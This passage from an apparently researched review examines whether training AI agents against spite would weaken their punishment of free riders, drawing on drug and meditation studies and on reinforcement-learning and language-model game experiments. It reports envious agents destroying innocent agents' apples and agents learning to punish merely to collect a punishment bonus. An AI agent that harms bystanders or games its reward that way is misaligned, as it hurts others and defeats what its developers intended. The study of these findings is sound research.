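This need not make the responders exploitable. Suppose those rates apply to an offer of 30 percent of the stake. The proposer keeps 70 percent if the responder accepts, so he can expect an average of 36 percent from responders on placebo and 46 percent from responders on citalopram. In both cases he would do better to offer half, provided that everyone accepts an equal split. The 30 percent offer earns him more than an equal split only when fewer than 29 percent of responders reject it.

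Citalopram makes people more averse to harm in general, rather than acting specifically on spite. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), 89 volunteers took citalopram or a placebo and then chose between earning more money and sparing someone electric shocks. The shocks were sometimes for a stranger and sometimes for the volunteers themselves, and the experimenters carried out one of the choices at the end. On placebo, the average volunteer would give up 44 pence to spare a stranger one shock and 35 pence to spare themselves one. On citalopram, the figures were 73 and 60 pence. Giving people the drug therefore resembles training an agent to avoid causing any harm more than it resembles training one against ill will.

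Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, propose that serotonin moves people along a single scale, from making sacrifices to hurt others, through indifference, to making sacrifices to help them. This is close to raising the baseline kindness *k* in the simple reciprocity model while leaving the response to misbehaviour unchanged. If they are right, citalopram should also reduce punishment on behalf of strangers, but few studies have tested this.

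Experiments that lower serotonin point in the same direction. They use a diet that depletes tryptophan, which the body turns into serotonin. Cerit and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rejected about 81 percent of very unfair offers after depletion and 65 percent without it. *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity* (Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt, 2021) found that depleted participants more often met expected aggression with aggression in a conflict game. But *Impulsive Choice and Altruistic Punishment Are Correlated and Increase in Tandem* (Crockett, Clark and colleagues) found that depletion made people choose more impulsively as well as punish more, so some of the extra punishment may come from impulsiveness rather than a stronger wish to hurt.

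Cerit and colleagues found no clear sign that tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin, makes people more forgiving. After six days, the 25 people who took supplements and the 22 who took a placebo did not differ significantly in how many offers they rejected. The supplement group rejected slightly more of the very unfair offers, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This difference became significant when the researchers excluded seven people who had accepted every offer, but excluding people for what they did after the treatment can create a difference that the treatment did not cause. The participants also took no capsules on the day of the test. It is still unclear whether the effect of a single dose would last through a longer treatment, which matters for the comparison with AI training because a developer wants a lasting change.

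Gabay, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game*, studied two drugs with stronger effects on mood and perception. Nineteen men played the game once without a drug and once after an injection of psilocybin, the active compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms. Psilocybin roughly halved the odds that they would reject an unfair offer from another person. It reduced the odds more, by 70 percent, when the men believed that a computer had generated the offer at random and that rejecting it would cost only themselves money. Greater kindness towards the proposer cannot explain this larger reduction. The men also knew they had taken the drug and always played without it first, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether gentleness reduces punishment.

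### Compassion training

The largest study of training, *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018), followed 332 adults for up to nine months. Two groups of about 80 people each completed three-month courses in attention, in compassion and gratitude, and in taking other people's perspective. A third group of about 80 took only the compassion course, and 90 people had no training. Each course began with a three-day retreat, followed by weekly meetings and about half an hour of daily practice.

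Before the training and after each course, the participants played economic games, helped other players in a computer maze and decided how much to donate to charities. From these tasks, the researchers calculated a score for altruistic behaviour. They calculated another for costly punishment from two games in which participants could spend one unit of money to take three from someone who had shared unfairly with them or with a stranger. The compassion course raised altruistic behaviour by about 0.3 standard deviations relative to the untrained group. The other two courses had no detectable effect on it. Punishment fell over time in every group, including the untrained one, probably because people became familiar with the games. No course detectably changed that decline.

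Altruism and punishment were also almost uncorrelated at every stage, at 0.07 or less. The more generous participants would have punished less if kindness and readiness to punish were opposite ends of one scale. Among trained participants, those whose altruism increased more tended to have smaller falls in punishment, with a correlation of 0.25. Böckler and colleagues suggest this means that caring for others and enforcing norms may go together. It could also mean that some people became less careful with their money, since both giving and punishing cost money.

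However, the punishment score may have been too unstable for the study to detect a modest effect. In the untrained group, people's scores before the study correlated only 0.22 to 0.27 with their scores three, six and nine months later, compared with 0.48 to 0.67 for altruism. If only a quarter of the variation in the punishment score reflects a lasting disposition, a change in that disposition looks half as large as it is. A true fall of 0.3 standard deviations would appear as about 0.15, and chance could easily produce a difference that big between groups of this size. Scores after the first session were more consistent, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.63, but measuring change from the starting point requires a reliable first score. The study makes a large fall in punishment unlikely, but it could have missed a fall as large as the rise in altruism.

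Weng, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, used a shorter course and an active control group. They randomly assigned 56 adults to practise compassion or reappraisal for half an hour a day over two weeks. The compassion group practised wishing people freedom from suffering, including someone they were in conflict with. The reappraisal group practised thinking about upsetting events in a less upsetting way. Both groups then watched one player split 100 points unfairly with another. In one game they could spend their own money to give the victim twice what they spent, and in the other to take twice what they spent from the divider.

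The compassion group spent an average of $1.14 on helping the victim, compared with 61 cents in the reappraisal group. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they punished. But the punishment analysis included only 41 people across both groups, because the researchers excluded anyone who doubted that the other players were real. With so few people, the study could reliably detect a difference only if it was almost 0.9 standard deviations or larger, which is three times the gain in altruism that Böckler and colleagues found after three months.

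It is also unclear whether the course made anyone kinder. The compassion group did not help significantly more than untrained people from a separate study, while the reappraisal group helped less than they did. The gap between the two trained groups may have come mostly from reappraisal making people less helpful. If compassion training barely changed how much people cared about the victim, it could hardly have changed how much they punished.

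Among 89 untrained people who saw an unfair division in the punishment game, Weng and colleagues found no correlation between self-reported concern for others and spending on punishment. Among the 37 who punished, however, those who reported more concern tended to spend less. This tendency came mainly from 21 punishers who had themselves divided money unfairly when they had the chance, which counts as a sign of selfish or spiteful motives in tests that compare a punisher's behaviour in different roles. It was weaker among the 10 who had divided fairly. A developer would hope for this pattern, in which concern for others restrains punishers with doubtful motives more than fair-minded ones, but these groups are far too small to establish it.

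### Retaliating for oneself and punishing for others

To find out whether gentle people give up revenge but still enforce norms, an experimenter must measure the two kinds of punishment separately. Böckler and colleagues combined them in one score, and Weng and colleagues measured only punishment by observers. Two other studies measured them separately.

In the second experiment by Gabay and colleagues, 20 men took MDMA (ecstasy) on one day and a placebo on another. Neither the men nor the experimenters were told which was which, though users can often tell. MDMA raised the men's average offer as proposers from 48 to 56 percent of the stake. As responders, they rejected fewer unfair offers. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 would mean that the drug made no difference. The last column shows what each ratio would mean for a person who otherwise rejects half of such offers.

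| Who made and received the unfair offer | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Rejections if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, to the participant | 0.57 | 0.41–0.80 | 36% |
| A person, to a stranger | 0.68 | 0.45–1.01 | 40% |
| A computer, to the participant | 0.85 | 0.56–1.30 | 46% |

The effect was statistically significant only for offers that another person made to the participant. But the estimate for offers to strangers just missed significance and lies well within the interval for offers to the participant, so the data do not show that MDMA affects retaliation more than punishment on behalf of others. The men who became more tolerant of offers to themselves also tended to become more tolerant of offers to strangers, with a correlation of about 0.67, which fits a general rise in kindness better than a selective loss of vengefulness.

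The rules also make rejection on a stranger's behalf a poor measure of norm enforcement. A participant who rejected an offer to a stranger lost nothing, but the stranger lost the little money he had been offered. A participant who had become kinder might accept the offer for the stranger's sake, however much he disapproved of the proposer. Gabay and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a different game, in which people with depleted serotonin became less willing to pay to punish as observers. Depletion has the opposite effect on people who receive unfair offers themselves, which suggests that the two kinds of punishment can change independently. However, the games differed too much to compare directly.

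*Compassion meditators show less anger, less punishment, and more compensation of victims* (McCall, Steinbeis and colleagues, 2014) provides the clearest evidence for the pattern. The researchers compared 18 people who had each spent at least three years in a Tibetan Buddhist retreat with 15 people of similar age who did not meditate. Participants believed they were playing with real people, but a computer made the other players' decisions. In each round, a divider with 100 units gave a recipient between 10 and 50. Participants had 50 units and could spend them to remove three times as much from the divider. They played both as the recipient and as an observer, in either order.

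The meditators punished less than the other group when they themselves were the victims, but McCall and colleagues report no difference when someone else was. The meditators also punished more as observers than as victims, which the other group did not. Both groups judged the same divisions to be unfair, but the meditators were less angry about unfair offers to themselves, and apparently also about unfair offers to others. This suggests that people can punish an offence against a stranger with relatively little anger, which counts against the second premise of the argument about spite.

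However, the test that found no difference between the groups as observers applies to a divider who gives away nothing, which never happened in the game. The meditators' punishment fell more steeply as the offers became fairer. When the divider gave away 10 units, the reported coefficients imply that a typical meditator spent about a fifth as much as a typical non-meditator punishing for herself, but 60 percent as much punishing for a stranger. When he gave away 30, she spent a little over a quarter as much in both cases. On this reading, the meditators punished less in both roles and kept much of their willingness to punish for others only when the division was very unfair.

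In another game, observers could also spend money to compensate the victim. After an offer of 10 units, the meditators spent about 12 units on compensation, compared with 7 in the other group, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they punished. Compensation repairs the harm to the victim but leaves the offender with everything he gained. It therefore matters that the meditators also continued to punish, because an agent that only compensated victims would not make free riding less profitable.

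People who choose to spend years in retreat may have been unusually forgiving before they began, and they have learned a teaching that asks them not to retaliate. McCall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of training from those of self-selection. Together, these studies give moderate evidence that gentler people retaliate less when they are wronged themselves. The evidence that they still enforce norms on behalf of others is much weaker, because it comes mostly from failures to find a difference in small samples. A proper test would randomly assign people to compassion training and measure how much they punish as victims and as observers, several times before and after the training, with punishment costing the same in each role.

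### How far the parallel with training an agent goes

An adult who starts a compassion course already has two motives to punish, anger and a sense that people should obey certain norms, so she may still punish if the course weakens one of them. An AI agent may not have both motives.

The changes in these experiments were also small or temporary. A few months of daily practice raised altruism by 0.3 standard deviations, and the drugs' effects were measured within a day. As in the simple reciprocity model, most people may keep punishing after a small gain in kindness because it does not bring them to the point where punishing stops being worthwhile. A developer can train an agent for much longer than any meditation course lasts, and could pass that point without first seeing a gradual decline in punishment.

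A more basic difference is that in gradient training, a program scores what a model does and adjusts its internal parameters to make highly scored behaviour more likely. The meditation students practised concern for others, and the researchers then checked whether this had affected punishment. Their teachers never scored their choices in a punishment game. The human studies are therefore a poor guide to training that penalises every harmful act. They are more relevant to a developer who rewards concern for others and leaves punishment out of the scoring, but even then an agent may not generalise from kindness to punishment as a person does.

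## Learning agents in simulated social dilemmas

In a computer simulation, a researcher can write a motive into one agent's goals, train another agent without it and compare the two, which nobody can do with people. The agents are trained by reinforcement learning. They begin by acting at random, receive a numerical reward for their actions, and gradually come to repeat whatever earns the most. If a researcher lowers an agent's reward whenever others are ahead of it, the agent learns to behave as if it minded being behind.

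Most of these simulations take place on a grid, where agents see only the squares around them and collect apples or berries. They punish by hitting another agent with a beam that fines it or temporarily disables it. The agents must learn to find an offender and aim, whereas people in laboratory experiments only have to enter a number to punish someone.

Researchers often use two games, Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more are left nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have stripped. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group does better if everyone holds back. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns them nothing. Cleanup is therefore a public goods game, and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025)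 finds that human players are tempted to free ride in it much as learning agents are. Such games are still a standard test for learning algorithms, and *SocialJax* (2025) provides a suite of them.

### Envy and guilt

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents the two dislikes in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, one of having less than others and one of having more. Agents collect apples at different times, so each compared running totals of recent rewards, with older rewards counting for less. The agents played in groups of five. Each apple gave a reward of 1, and any agent could fire a beam that reduced its own reward by 1 and that of the agent it hit by 50.

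| Dislike built into the reward | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents fail to cooperate | Agents fail to cooperate |
| Being behind | Large improvement, even if only one agent in five has it | No improvement |
| Being ahead | Small improvement if all five have it | Large improvement, with two agents doing much of the cleaning |

In Harvest, the envious agents fined over-harvesters, and a single envious agent could keep the other four from exhausting the apples. Agents without envy had the same fining beam but still failed to cooperate. If a developer trained the envy out of the only envious agent in such a group, no agent would have a reason to fine the others.

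One envious agent was enough partly because it gave up so little of its own reward to fine others. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a lone enforcer never punishes when it must give up 1 token to remove 3. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with an envy setting, α, of 5. In a group of five, Fehr and Schmidt's condition implies that a lone enforcer with that α will punish if it gives up less than about 0.21 for each unit it removes, and in Harvest it gave up 0.02. The condition describes a game played once, so it is only a rough guide here, but it suggests that a lone envious agent would not have policed the group at the usual laboratory ratio of 1 to 3. Even at Harvest's lower ratio, fines consumed much of what the group gained from having more apples.

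Envy did not help in Cleanup because a fined agent had no easy way to discover that it should leave the orchard, find the waste and clear it, and the fine did not make doing so more attractive. In Harvest, a fined agent only had to stop picking.

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the envy signal until some time after the over-harvesting, and the benefit disappeared. This suggests that envy helped these agents by making it immediately rewarding to fine an over-harvester. Without envy, the reward comes only much later, when more apples have grown, and an agent that learns by trial and error has great difficulty connecting the apples to the fine. An agent that could foresee the later apples might not need envy.

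The same envy led agents to harm others who had done nothing wrong. In a separate game, two agents sat in different rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples the richer one had not yet collected, but it gained nothing by doing so. Envious agents pressed the button, while selfish agents did not. Punishing free riders and harming innocent people are inseparable in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, and agents trained on a reward based on it did both.

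Agents that disliked being ahead needed no fines to solve Cleanup, but they had to make up most of the group, and Hughes and colleagues call them "quite exploitable". In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) studied agents that valued other agents' rewards and also preferred equal ones. In both games, these agents earned more in total and shared it more equally than inequity-averse agents did, although all of them could use fines. Agents that are kind to one another can apparently do without envy, but the exploitable agents in Cleanup suggest that kindness may not be enough in mixed groups.

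### Whether punishing has to pay

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) came closest to switching the motive to punish on and off. Its five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate. After each round, agents could punish defectors or cooperators. An agent lost 10 points by punishing and took only 3 from its target, but it received a reward if the target was a defector. This reward was 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2.

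The experiments tested second-party punishment, third-party punishment and both together, each with and without letting agents choose their partners. Agents that chose their partners could see everyone's reputation. An agent's reputation rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator.

When punishing a defector reduced the agent's reward by 3, no population learned to punish or to cooperate. A good reputation could have made up for the loss by attracting more partners, but it did not. When punishing a defector instead increased the agent's reward by 2, all populations learned to cooperate. Even then, agents learned to choose cooperators as partners but did not learn to favour punishers in general, although populations with second-party punishment did learn to favour agents that punished defectors. Learning agents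 thus have the same second-order free-rider problem as the populations in evolutionary models.

Dasgupta and Musolesi note that the reward of 12 could represent either the agent's satisfaction in punishing or something it receives from outside, such as the offender's property. A learning algorithm treats both the same way. The experiment therefore shows that punishing must be worthwhile for the agent, but not that the agent must be hostile. A developer who removed a hostile motive from such an agent could keep it punishing by giving it an external reward instead.

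Populations with both second-party and third-party punishment cooperated the most and learned to do so fastest, but earned the least, because they had twice as many opportunities to punish cooperators. Those with only second-party punishment cooperated a little less than the others and earned the most. At first they punished cooperators a great deal, and cooperation rose sharply only around the 350th of 2,000 episodes. After that, they punished almost nobody except defectors. Third-party punishers never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, possibly because defectors became rare before all the agents had learned whom to punish.

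#### Punishing by rule

Another way around the second-order problem is to give the agent no choice about punishing. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained a separate network to recognise actions that hurt the agent. When another agent takes such an action, a fixed formula sets how likely the agent is to punish and how severely. The agent learns how to play the game, but it cannot learn to free-ride by leaving the punishment to others.

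Their public goods game has five players, each with 1 unit to contribute or keep. The pot triples, so a contributor gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4. If each of the other four fines a free rider δ, free riding stops paying when

4δ > 0.4,

that is, when δ is above 0.1. In practice, agents needed fines of 0.3 to reach full cooperation reliably, but then did so even when punishing cost them 1.4. The cost mattered so little because an agent had to punish others whether or not it contributed itself, so it could not avoid the cost by free riding.

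Tang and colleagues also used four grid games in which punishing took as much reward from the punisher as from the target, the ratio at which most human free riders stopped punishing. Their agents cooperated in all four games, but ordinary learners with an optional punishing action mostly did not. One of the learners that failed had a separate network for punishing, which the researchers trained to maximise the whole group's reward, and it still did not learn to punish effectively. This result is particularly relevant to a well-meaning agent, because valuing the group's success was not enough when the learner had to discover by trial and error that punishment would lead to it.

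The formula makes an agent punish less often if punishment isn't working. Against an opponent that always defected, the agent punished frequently at first and then largely stopped. This keeps it from punishing to no effect, but a free rider that can keep defecting long enough escapes punishment, as it would with a person who punishes only for the effects of each act. When all the agents were learning, the adjustment barely changed what they earned, because defectors began cooperating before the others cut back on punishment.

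According to *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), most learning methods for social dilemmas still rely on punishment rules that come from outside the agent, which limits how far agents can work out their own sanctions. Much of the research therefore assumes that somebody will punish, and training against spite puts that assumption in doubt.

### Learning whom to punish

An agent that is willing to punish may still punish the wrong agents. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) examines how agents learn whom to punish. Groups of eight agents collected berries of 24 colours, with each berry worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent got only 1 point for each further berry. In some groups, a rule forbade eating this colour, and any agent that ate it got a mark the others could see. Agents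 could punish each other with a beam. The agent that used it lost 20 points, and the agent it hit lost 35. If the agent it hit was marked, the punisher received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

Without the rule, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effects came too long after eating it. With the rule, they first became skilled at hitting marked agents and only then learned to leave the forbidden berry alone. Adding a second, pointless rule against a harmless berry led groups to eat less poison and, in the middle of training, to earn significantly more in total, though the advantage did not last to the end. Some groups with only the useful rule also relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, while groups with both rules did not.

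Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice, since more rules mean more offences and more chances to learn how to punish them. The result suggests that an agent trained only among well-behaved partners might misdirect its punishment when it meets a free rider. However, berries were plentiful, so the agents' interests did not conflict with the group's, as Dasgupta and Musolesi point out. The experiment provides evidence about how agents learn to enforce a rule, but not about whether enforcement overcomes free riding.

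In the simulations above, the researchers decided what counted as an offence. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents learn this from one another. Each agent has a second network, trained on every punishment in the group, that predicts what the group will punish. The agent then receives a bonus for punishing someone the group would punish and a penalty twice as large for punishing anyone else.

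This motive differs from spite because the bonus depends on whether the punishment agrees with the group's standard, not on the target's loss. An agent motivated only by this bonus would not be spiteful by the Center's definition, yet it would accept a loss to punish a free rider if the bonus was large enough. This is the clearest example in these studies of norm enforcement without a wish to harm.

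Groups with the bonus free rode less and earned more than groups without it, even after counting the losses from punishment. One game was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of waste, in which agents had to agree on which kind to clear. In the other, they had to agree on a colour of berry to plant. Agents without the bonus still hit one another, and in the berry game they did so about as often as agents with it, since hitting a rival is also a way to get its fruit. The bonus helped by changing whom agents hit. A developer who removed only the motive to enforce norms could therefore end up with agents that still punished, but for competitive reasons.

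The method has two serious weaknesses. First, agents enforce whatever standard emerges, and some groups settled on a berry colour that none of their members preferred. Second, agents can learn to punish just to collect the bonus for punishing. When Tang and colleagues tried the method in a two-agent game, both agents ended up punishing every action and earned very little from the game itself.

When the predicting network kept learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose quickly and then declined. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once free riding became rare, the network may have had too few examples of it and forgotten what to punish. They stopped its learning early to prevent this.

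Tang and colleagues measured how much it matters that agents punish the right behavior. They replaced their trained network with a random one, so agents still punished but didn't know which behavior deserved it. The table gives the group's total reward.

| Game | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting coins without taking the partner's | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Clearing snow that blocks everyone | 119.6 | 31.8 |
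| Hunting together instead of alone | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| Leaving berries that damage the common supply | 439.3 | 60.6 |

Willingness to punish helped little without the ability to recognise an offence. But the network is trained to detect actions that reduce the punisher's own reward, whether or not they break a norm. Harm to the punisher and norm violations largely coincide in these games, but in a market, a competitor that offers a better price hurts its rivals without breaking any rule.

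### From reward terms to language models

The researchers trained their groups with or without a punitive term from the start, so their comparisons do not show what would happen if a developer retrained the punishers in a group that had already learned to cooperate.

Even in a simulation, a trained agent keeps its habits until further training changes them, so deleting the envy term from the reward does not directly remove the behaviour it produced. The term specifies what the researcher rewarded, which may differ from what the agent learned. An agent trained with it may have learned to fine whoever is picking apples fastest, without representing anything like a comparison of earnings.

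A language model has no explicit parameter for aversion to earning less than others. It first learns to predict human writing, which is full of both malice and principled punishment. Several of the models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* punished high contributors more than low ones, and there is no parameter a developer can check to see why. A developer can penalise harmful behaviour in such a model, but cannot know in advance which motive the penalty will weaken.

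Agents in the Harvest game needed envy partly because they could not learn that fining others now would mean more apples later. A language model is trained on many accounts of how punishment deters free riders, so it could in principle punish for deterrence alone.

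## Language models in punishment games

Training against spite can only remove punishment that a model would otherwise carry out. Researchers have tested language models in many of the games that economists use to study people, and the same model can punish almost every offender in one game and almost nobody in another. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, has been tested in enough of these experiments to show how widely a model's rate of punishment can vary.

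| Situation | How often GPT-4o punished |
|---|---|
| It sees one stranger treat another selfishly, once | 98 of 100 trials |
| The same situation in a second experiment | Every trial |
| Another player treats GPT-4o itself selfishly, once | 13 of 100 trials |
| It meets a series of partners whose recent conduct it can see | 1.65% of encounters |
| It plays a public goods game for 15 rounds and can reward or punish | Almost never |

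A developer who tested GPT-4o only in the first situation would conclude that it strongly enforces norms and that training against spite could remove much of this punishment. The last two situations suggest that there is very little to remove, and they are closer to the long-term group work in which punishment matters most.

### Single encounters

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran six one-shot games 100 times each with pairs of models from four developers. Each pair has one model that answers directly and one reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The table shows results for three of the pairs. The first column gives the average smallest share of the stake that the model would accept in the ultimatum game, and the other columns give the number of trials out of 100.

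| Model | Smallest share accepted | Punished when it was the victim | Punished for a stranger | Contributed in a public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13 | 98 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 7% | 4 | 59 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 8% | 74 | 81 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 90 | 95 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 22% | 79 | 100 | 0 |

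OpenAI's reasoning model o1 punished less than GPT-4o in all three punishment games, although the difference in the ultimatum game could be due to chance (*p* = 0.083). Li and Shirado think o1 generally gives up less for other people, whether by contributing or by punishing. If so, training a model to reason could weaken norm enforcement even if nobody trains it against spite.

Results from the other model families only partly support this. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart. But DeepSeek-R1 demanded more in the ultimatum game than DeepSeek-V3 and punished slightly more often on behalf of strangers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also punished more in those two games when its extended thinking was on. Reasoning made the models less cooperative in all four families, but its only consistent effect on punishment was that models paid less often to punish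 when they were the victims.

In the ultimatum game, all six models in the table would accept a small fraction of the stake, whereas more than half of the responders in Henrich and colleagues' 15 societies rejected an offer of a tenth. Someone who knew this could keep most of the stake in every deal with one of these models, a weakness that the punishment rates don't show. GPT-4o is the most lopsided of the six. It let others take advantage of it but punished nearly everyone who took advantage of a stranger. The Tokyo residents who rejected unfair offers to themselves and did nothing for strangers showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o's behavior looks like an extreme version of what the long-term meditators did.

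### Groups that last

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would choose to join a group with sanctions. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups, only one of which let its members reward and punish each other. Each agent then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared among the group's members. Finally, members of the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

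The human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that the researchers adapted. They tested the models between January and March 2025.

| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Tokens each agent spent on punishment per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% in the final rounds | 18.3 | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
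| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 | 2.6 |

The last column follows from the rules and the agents' average earnings. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so if a group earned less than its contributions should have produced, punishment, which destroys 4 tokens for each one spent, must account for the difference. By this calculation, GPT-4o agents did not punish. Llama agents did, but they spent so much on rewards that punishment was a tiny share of their sanctions.

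The four models that do not reason at length cooperated about as well as people or somewhat less well. None of their agents free rode, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The researchers doubt that these models understand deterrence and suggest that they may simply favour friendly interactions. But rewards can deter free riding without anyone wanting to harm free riders, if only contributors receive them. In a group of seven, an agent gains about 15 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them. If every other member spends all its sanctioning tokens on rewards for contributors, a contributor receives about 20, which is more than it would gain by free riding.

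One drawback of this method is that members have to keep giving rewards as long as everyone cooperates, whereas a credible threat of punishment uses no tokens when everyone obeys. Another is that an agent can collect rewards and keep its own sanctioning tokens, which is second-order free riding again. More importantly, the experiment did not test whether these agents would withhold rewards from a free rider, because every member of a group was a copy of the same cooperative model.

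The reasoning models did free ride, but in groups of their own. Agents running on o1-mini free rode in 69 percent of their decisions and those running on o1-preview in 51 percent, though o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini completed only one run each. In one explanation of its choice, o1-mini wrote that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so the best strategy was to contribute nothing. It behaved like the selfish player of economic theory, who free rides for personal gain rather than to hurt others and is the reason groups need punishers.

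#### Partners who change

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied agents that never met the same partner twice. In each of 12 rounds, an agent could give some of its resources to another, who received double the amount. The giver could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, and what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that. The six agents that earned the most survived into the next generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. In a second version, a giver could also spend resources to take twice as much away from the recipient.

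| Model | Effect of adding punishment on final resources | Encounters in which the agent punished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Substantial rise | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o | Little change | 1.65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Substantial fall | 14.29% |

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use punishment to cooperate better, but Claude punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters, or roughly four of the 7,200 or so in five runs of ten generations. The threat alone may have helped, since the instructions warned agents that others might punish them. The improvement could also have been luck. Without punishment, Claude's groups cooperated in three runs and failed in the other two, apparently depending on whether agents happened to give about half of their resources at the start. With only five runs in each version, one or two lucky starts could produce a large difference in the average.

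Claude's groups did have a milder sanction, giving less to those who had given little. One agent's strategy in the tenth generation was to start by giving 62 percent of its resources and cut its gift to anyone who had given less than 24 percent. But the strategy also set a minimum gift of 25 percent, so even a partner who never gave anything would have received that amount, doubled. This forgiveness did little damage among copies of Claude, but a free rider from outside could have exploited it.

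GPT-4o's agents had much more reason to punish, because their groups drifted towards giving almost nothing, but they punished in fewer than one encounter in 60. The instructions told every agent to end up with as many units as possible, which discourages an agent that follows them literally from spending units to punish a partner it will never meet again. In single encounters, GPT-4o punished almost every time. The difference has at least two possible causes, the stated goal and the number of other actions available to the agent.

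### Whether the punished agents respond

Even when language models punish, their groups often don't contribute more as a result. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, copies of the same Qwen 2.5 model played the four-player public goods game for ten rounds, with and without a punishment stage. Model size is the number of adjustable parameters, in billions. The last column shows how many more points of punishment an agent received for each additional token it contributed, so a positive number means agents punished generosity.

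| Size of model | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Final contributions were lower with punishment at every size, whereas among people they were much higher. Misdirected punishment can explain only part of this. The agents of size 3 punished high and low contributors about equally, and their contributions fell the most. But the largest agents mainly punished low contributors, as people do, and still got no benefit from it. This may be because, as the paper finds more broadly, these models seem to settle on a level of contribution suited to the type of game and keep to it regardless of what happens in later rounds, so punishing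 them would have little effect on what they contribute.

The evidence has serious limits. It comes from a single researcher's working draft and covers only one family of models. The agents announced their punishments in free text, and any answer the program could not parse was counted as zero, so the figures may understate how much the agents punished. The agents' tendency to punish high contributors also changed considerably with the wording of the instructions.

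A broader comparison, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), found a similar problem. Punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models for which the researchers could compare games with and without it. Contributions fell furthest among the models that punished most (a rank correlation of −0.84), while the two that never punished kept contributions steady. The researchers conclude that agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. Falling contributions could also lead to more punishment, because they give agents more free riders to punish. But that would not explain why groups did worse with the punishment stage than without it.

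At least one model has reproduced the human pattern. In an example from *Bias Cascade* (2026), agents punished low contributors in every run, and their final contributions were always higher than those of agents who could not punish. After the first few punishments, the groups kept their contributions up without further punishment, much like the people in Gächter, Renner and Sefton's 50-round game. The paper presents this as a case of complete success, so it isn't evidence that most language models behave this way. Training a model like this against spite would risk losing the punishment and the higher contributions that came with it.

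### Describing punishment and paying for it

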